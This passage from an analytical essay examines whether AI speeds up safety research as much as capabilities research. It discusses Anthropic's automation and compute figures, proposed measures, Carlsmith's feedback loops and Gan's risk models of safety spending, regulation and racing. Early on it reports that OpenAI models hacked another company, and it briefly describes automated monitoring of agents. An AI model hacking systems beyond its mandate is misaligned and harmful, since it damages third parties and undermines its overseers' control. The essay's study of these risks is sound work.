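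The 26 percent figure also covers both fields together. If a tenth of the work is safety research, the index would be 26 percent whether Claude led none of the safety research and 29 percent of the rest, or all of the safety research and 18 percent of the rest.

OpenAI's figures have the same limitation. Its reports of an automated research "intern" and of 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday cover its whole research organisation. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI also noted, in its blog post about this progress, that it had paused some training after finding that its models had hacked another company, Hugging Face. So a safety failure can slow capabilities research directly, however fast research is being automated.

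Anthropic later warned, in a revised prospectus for its shares quoted in thezvi's *AI #193*, that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The quoted sentence also gives no separate estimate for safety research.

Anthropic reports computing power separately for the two fields. Mint reports that in one week of July 2026, safety received about 6 percent of the computing power for AI research and development, but about 12 percent of the AI-driven part. If the AI-driven part is a subset of the total, the AI-driven share of computing power was about 2.1 times as high in safety research as in capabilities research. At face value, AI is doing a larger share of safety research than of capabilities research.

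But capabilities research includes very large training runs, which could make its AI-driven share look small even if agents did most of the intellectual work. Much of the safety figure could also be routine monitoring, since Ghaffary describes it as computing power for "safety monitoring", not research. Anthropic calls the shares conservative estimates. The data are a reason to doubt that capabilities research is far ahead in automation, but they cover only one week at one company and can't overturn Wehner's forecast.

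Monitoring is already highly automated. Around 30,000 agents work at Anthropic at any one time, and software checks every action before they carry it out. Another system flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. This monitoring protects the company from its own agents, but it isn't research into making the next model safe.

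### Measures that would separate the fields

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of research automation, and several could show which field AI is speeding up more:

| Measure | How it would compare the fields | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI on research tasks | Scores on safety tasks against scores on capabilities tasks | Most existing tests cover software engineering |
| Trials of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams | How much AI adds to people's work in each field | Expensive, and results depend on the people and tasks chosen |
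| Staff surveys | Speed-ups reported by safety teams and pre-training teams | People may misjudge their own speed-up |
| Staff numbers by team | Whether one field needs fewer people than before | Staff numbers also change for other reasons |

Chan and colleagues think the tests and surveys are the easiest for companies to start with. Trials take much more effort but would answer the question most directly. A company could give the same agents the same number of hours on a set of safety problems and a set of capabilities problems, then compare the results with what its researchers achieve in each field. The hardest part would be choosing problems that represent each field, including those without clear scores.

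Surveys are better for comparing fields than for measuring the speed-up in either one. If every team overestimates its speed-up by the same factor, such as by reporting fourfold when the truth is twofold, the ratio between teams is still right. The ratio would be wrong if one group were more optimistic than the other, which might happen if safety researchers spend more time checking AI-generated work and so notice more of its faults.

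AI developers routinely report how their models do on research tasks, but Chan and colleagues want more tests of work that matters mainly for safety. Anthropic has published a staff survey on whether Claude Opus 4.5 could fully automate the job of a junior machine-learning researcher, but the question doesn't separate safety from capabilities. Anthropic's division of computing power between the two fields comes closest to a comparison, although it measures resources rather than the speed of automation.

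No developer appears to have published speed-ups for its safety and capabilities teams side by side. IT之家 reports that the index has 378 categories at its finest level of detail. As a first step, Anthropic could label each one as safety, capabilities or both, and use its existing data to publish a separate index for each field.

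## What do published models that automate both fields find?

Without published speed-ups for safety research, anyone who models both fields has to assume a figure. The most detailed recent models assume that better AI makes capabilities research ten times as productive and doesn't help safety research at all. In their main scenario, a company that develops AI at full speed has a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. That chance would fall to about 16 percent if safety research sped up as much as capabilities research does and nothing else in the scenario changed. The models are therefore more useful for deciding how to divide computing power than for predicting how far behind safety will be. (The 16 percent and the other worked figures below come from no source unless one is named.)

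Three questions help compare the models: how safety progress depends on effort in each model, whether better AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research, and whether the conclusion holds if either assumption changes.

### Carlsmith's two feedback loops

In his talk on automating alignment, Joe Carlsmith describes two feedback loops qualitatively. In the first, better AI does more capabilities research, which pushes out the capability frontier. In the second, people use the AI they can already trust to do safety research, assess risks and help restrain development. This widens the safety range, the capabilities that people can handle safely, and lets them trust more capable AI with the same work.

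Under Carlsmith's condition, the safety loop must outpace or restrain the capabilities loop at every stage. Suppose the safety range initially extends 50 percent beyond the frontier, the frontier doubles every year and the range doubles every 18 months. The frontier then moves beyond the range after 21 months. To prevent this, people would have to speed up the safety loop or slow the frontier before then.

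Because the condition must hold "at every stage", it rules out some paths that look fine in the long run. If AI learns to do capabilities research first, safety research may eventually catch up, but the condition fails in the meantime. Recovery may also be hard, because the safety loop needs AI labour that people can trust. If the newest systems are outside the range, safety researchers have to use older ones, while capabilities researchers may be less cautious about using the newest.

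Carlsmith doesn't specify a returns curve for safety or say how much AI speeds up either loop. His condition therefore holds whatever those values are, but it isn't enough to determine whether safety will keep up. In the two-field equations, whether safety keeps up depends on the difficulty exponents and on how much safety each capability level requires.

### One company and three uses for its computers

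Li Gan's papers from autumn 2026 do use equations. A single company divides its computing power between capabilities research, safety research and customers. In Gan's main scenario, the equations are:

speed of capabilities = c × 10^F × (x × K)^(1/2)

speed of safety = p × [1/2 + 1/2 × (s / 0.05)^(1/2)]

danger per month = [h(F) + k(F) × speed of capabilities] × e^(−S)

F is capability, on a scale from 0 (AI that automates coding) to 1 (AI that beats top experts at practically everything). K is the company's total computing power, and x and s are the shares of it used for capabilities and safety research. S is safety knowledge, and c and p are constants. h measures how dangerous it is to have an AI at level F, and k measures how dangerous it is to develop a stronger one.

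The first equation has two terms that the second lacks. One is 10^F, which makes research ten times as productive by the end because better AI helps with it. The other is K, the computing power, which doubles every six months and so grows eightfold in 18 months. With a research elasticity of 1/2, that growth makes research about 2.8 times as fast. Together they speed up capabilities research 28-fold, while a company that keeps safety's share constant learns no more about safety in the last month than in the first.

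These are the main inputs:

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Time from F = 0 to F = 1 at full speed | 18 months | A judgement by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | The same group's judgement |
| Chance of catastrophe under strict safety rules | 40% | The same group's judgement |
| Shares for capabilities, safety and customers | 50%, 5%, 45% | Assumed |
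| Research elasticity | 1/2 | Assumed |
| Rise in research productivity from better AI | Tenfold | Assumed |
| Safety learning that needs no dedicated computing power | Half of the usual amount | Assumed |
| Safety productivity, p | 0.086 a month | Fitted to the 40% |

As Gan says, his numbers describe a scenario and aren't measurements. The value of p is especially uncertain. Gan gets it by treating the strict safety rules as a 12-month pause at the start and calculating how productive safety research must be for that pause to cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. If the forecasters had said 30 percent instead of 40, p would be 0.117, and if they had said 50, it would be 0.060.

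Capabilities accelerate so much that the second half of the scale takes only about three months. Those three months contain three quarters of the danger but only a sixth of the safety learning.

If safety's share of computing power stays constant in this model, safety knowledge grows by the same amount each month, however much computing power the company has. If the company's computing power doubled overnight and the shares stayed the same, capabilities research would speed up by 41 percent and safety research would not speed up at all. Safety still appears to have logarithmic returns, because the computing power it uses grows exponentially over the same months. Once development is well under way, each doubling of all the computing power ever spent on safety comes with a 40 percent cut in danger at any given capability level, but the cut results from the time that passes during the doubling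 rather than from the added computing power.

### What if AI helped safety research just as much?

Suppose safety learning sped up exactly as capabilities research does. Dividing one speed by the other then removes both the growth of computing power and the help from better AI. Safety knowledge rises in proportion to capability and reaches 7.0 by the end instead of 1.55. Keeping the danger functions h and k as they are gives these results at full speed:

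| How much safety learning speeds up by the end | Final safety knowledge | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (Gan's assumption) | 1.55 | 75% |
| Tenfold, from better AI | 3.3 | 41% |
| 28-fold, from better AI and more computing power | 7.0 | 16% |

We can't conclude that the true risk is 16 percent, because the 75 percent is an input, and the forecasters who chose it may already have allowed for AI's help with safety research. If they did, the risk stays at 75 percent, and a bigger boost to safety research implies that the systems are more dangerous than Gan assumes. Either way, we can't use his model to learn whether automated safety research will be enough, because he assumes the answer.

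Gan does try milder changes. If the part of safety learning that uses computing power also grows as computing power increases, the risk at full speed falls from 75 to 59 percent. In another version, safety productivity triples as AI improves, but he lowers its starting value so that the company learns as much in total as before. The risk then rises slightly, to 78 percent, because more of the knowledge arrives after the danger it could have reduced.

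### Where extra safety work should come from

Gan asks whether computing power for safety should come from customers or from capabilities research. Taking it from customers doesn't change when the company reaches each capability level. If it comes from capabilities research, development slows, so the company also has more time to learn about safety before each level. Taking computing power from capabilities research therefore reduces cumulative danger by about 25 percent more per unit. But it also delays better AI services and the date when the company can stop this research and give the computing power to customers.

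To compare the options, Gan measures both in services that customers lose. In most of his results, the company may give up 11.5 percent of the services it would normally provide during the 18 months. Taking this amount from customers and keeping the shares constant raises safety's share from 5 to 14.8 percent and cuts the risk from 75 to 57.7 percent. The reduction is modest for a near tripling of safety's share because learning speeds up by only 36 percent. Half of learning doesn't depend on the share, and the other half grows with the share's square root.

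Better timing lowers the risk by nearly 7 percentage points more. The best plan that Gan found starts with more than a third of all computing power in safety research and is back at 5 percent by the middle of the capability scale. It costs customers the same and cuts the risk to 51 percent. Early safety work is cheap because the company has less computing power to sell and its AI is less useful, and the knowledge protects everything that comes later. (If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the same kind of plan cuts it to 14 percent.)

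The best source of computing power for extra safety work depends on how much of the company's computing power customers can use once development ends. If they can use more than 63.5 percent, finishing early is valuable to them, so the extra computing power should come from their current share. If they can use less, some of it should come from capabilities research. But if capabilities research already takes more than 64 percent, the extra should come from there regardless of how much customers can use later. Gan cites Anthropic's financial statements, which show that at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. This total includes free users and safety work, so capabilities research could still be below 64 percent.

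The 63.5 percent figure depends on how much AI boosts capabilities research. It rises to 78.6 percent with a threefold boost and falls to 53.9 percent with a thirtyfold boost. Both figures are still below the 95 percent of computing power that customers could use in Gan's optimistic case and above the 45 percent in his pessimistic one, so the answer in each case stays the same.

The returns to safety research matter more. If nine tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, the figure rises to 116 percent, so capabilities research should always pay. Extra computing power then adds little safety knowledge, while slower development still adds a lot. If safety research is only a tenth as productive as in the main scenario, the figure falls to 38.2 percent, and customers should pay even in the pessimistic case. Slower development then mostly adds months with dangerous systems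 and produces little new knowledge.

A boost to safety research could also weaken the case for spending early. Gan shows that computing power for safety should fall over the period, relative to computing power for customers, unless safety productivity rises by more than a factor of about 3.2. If safety research got the tenfold rise that he gives capabilities research, it would exceed that threshold. Later spending wouldn't necessarily be better, but his proof would no longer rule it out.

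### Choosing a rule without knowing safety's productivity

Gan also asks what a regulator should do when nobody knows how productive safety research is. He sets up 13 versions of the model and tries 11,804 rules for dividing the computing power in each. A rule's "regret" in a version is how much higher the chance of catastrophe is under that rule than under the best of the 11,804 for that version. He picks the rule whose largest regret across the versions is smallest, so he doesn't need to say how likely each version is.

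With the usual 11.5 percent limit on lost services, and customers able to use all the computing power that research frees at the end, this rule gives 50 percent to capabilities, 14.5 percent to safety and the rest to customers. Here are some of the versions:

| Safety research | Risk at full speed | Risk under the rule | Regret, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the main scenario | 75% | 58% | 0 |
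| Half as productive | 94% | 88% | 0 |
| A quarter as productive | 98% | 97% | 0 |
| One and a half times as productive | 51% | 31% | 0 |
| Half of early knowledge lost by the end | 87% | 77% | 0 |
| Also advances capabilities | 75% | 59% | 5.4 |

The regulator can divide computing power almost optimally without knowing how productive safety research is, because the same rule is best across a wide range of productivities. That rule still leaves a 31 percent risk in one version of the model and a 97 percent risk in another.

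Spillovers from safety to capabilities are the exception. In the last row, a fifth of the computing power given to safety also advances capabilities. Extra safety work then partly makes up for slower capabilities research, so customers lose less from it, and a regulator who knew this could justify more of it. On these assumptions, the regulator would gain more from learning whether safety research also advances capabilities than from learning whether safety research is weak.

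That conclusion covers only the productivities Gan tried, the lowest of which is a quarter of the fitted value. He also compares only fixed rules, so the regulator can't change course after learning more.

### Promising a limit on danger and a deadline

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* uses the same equations to examine whether a regulator can guarantee both that danger never exceeds a monthly limit and that no capability level arrives more than 12 months late. The deadline matters because a rival would need about a year to catch up, according to an estimate by the AI Futures Project.

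Even if the company puts all its computing power into safety research, it needs 17.2 months at the fitted productivity to make the final system safe enough. It has 30 months, 18 at full speed and 12 of delay. If the productivity of safety research is less than 0.57 times the fitted value (17.2/30), the company cannot keep both promises.

The paper's "learn-then-replay" plan comes close to this limit. During the one-year delay described earlier, safety research gets all the computing power. Capabilities research then needs only an eighth of it and safety research gets the rest, so none is left to serve customers until development ends.

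This plan meets both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the fitted value. At 0.69 times, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent. Between 0.57 and 0.69 times, nobody knows whether any plan works. Customers lose 13 percent of the services they would have received over five years, including everything from the first two years. A regulator who was sure of the fitted productivity could meet both promises with a loss of only 4.1 percent, using a plan that starts with seven and a half months of learning.

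If safety productivity instead starts at its usual value and triples as AI improves, the plan needs slightly less at the start, 0.64 times the fitted value. The theoretical minimum falls much further, to 0.22, so a plan in which learning happens later might do far better. If productivity stays flat but half of the early knowledge is lost by the end, the plan needs 1.07 times the fitted value, so it fails at the fitted value.

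The paper separately tests the timing of a one-year pause during which 55 percent of computing power goes to safety research. An immediate pause is best whether productivity stays flat or triples, and putting a tenfold rise into the paper's formula gives the same answer. A long wait, until month 9.2, is best only if productivity triples and half of the early knowledge is also lost, and even then it only reduces the risk from 30 to 27 percent. The advice to learn early therefore holds fairly well when AI helps with safety research, as long as what researchers learn from weaker systems still applies to stronger ones.

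The advice to slow down is less robust. If safety research produces no knowledge, holding capabilities research to 7.7 percent of computing power raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends more time with dangerous systems. A 12-month pause at the start still lowers the risk by 4.7 points, because the first system isn't very dangerous and the company has more computing power after the pause, so it gets through the dangerous levels faster.

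A monthly limit on danger can also backfire. One test sets the productivity of safety research to a quarter of the fitted value and makes the systems less dangerous, so that the risk at full speed stays at 75 percent. A company that slows down to stay under the limit falls 52 months behind and ends up with a risk 20 percentage points higher than at full speed because, although each month is safer, there are far more of them.

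### When companies race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* adds competition to the model. Each of three companies gains by arriving first but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. The paper sets the strength of competition so that all three put half of their computing power into capabilities research, and they reach the end in 18 months. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the risk from 75 percent to 4.1 percent. If the companies kept racing but all had to raise safety's share to 25 percent, the risk would fall only to 53.6 percent.

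Slowing down helps much more than extra safety work here because knowledge depends mainly on how many months the company has to accumulate it. In 69 months, a company at the usual 5 percent share accumulates 5.9 units of knowledge instead of 1.55, which divides the danger of its final system by about 380 instead of 4.7. To move that slowly while its computing power keeps doubling every six months, the company would have to put less than 0.1 percent of that power into capabilities research.

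Safety researchers probably couldn't keep learning at the same rate for so long. On the slow path, AI would stay in the lower half of the capability scale for more than five years. If researchers ran out of useful things to learn from those systems, or if the lessons didn't apply to stronger ones, slowing down would help less than the paper finds. If safety learning sped up as AI and computing power grew, racing would also be less dangerous. The prize and the shared danger would still give companies a reason to go too fast, but the gain from stopping them could be much smaller.

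### The models side by side

| Model | Returns to safety effort | Does better AI speed up safety research? | What survives a change in these assumptions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's two loops | Not specified | Yes, by an unspecified amount | The condition survives, but it makes no forecast |
| Gan | Steady each month; half responds to the square root of safety's share | No | The best fixed rule survives moderate changes in productivity; the level of risk doesn't |
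| *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* | The same | No, but some tests let it triple | Learning early survives if the knowledge lasts; the guarantee needs a minimum productivity |
| *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* | The same, with safety's share normally fixed | No | The incentive to race survives; the benefit of slowing down could shrink |

The last three rows count as one piece of evidence because they share an author, a safety equation and one group's judgements about risk. All three also measure safety by how much it reduces danger, and according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, nobody has measured how productive safety research is in those terms.
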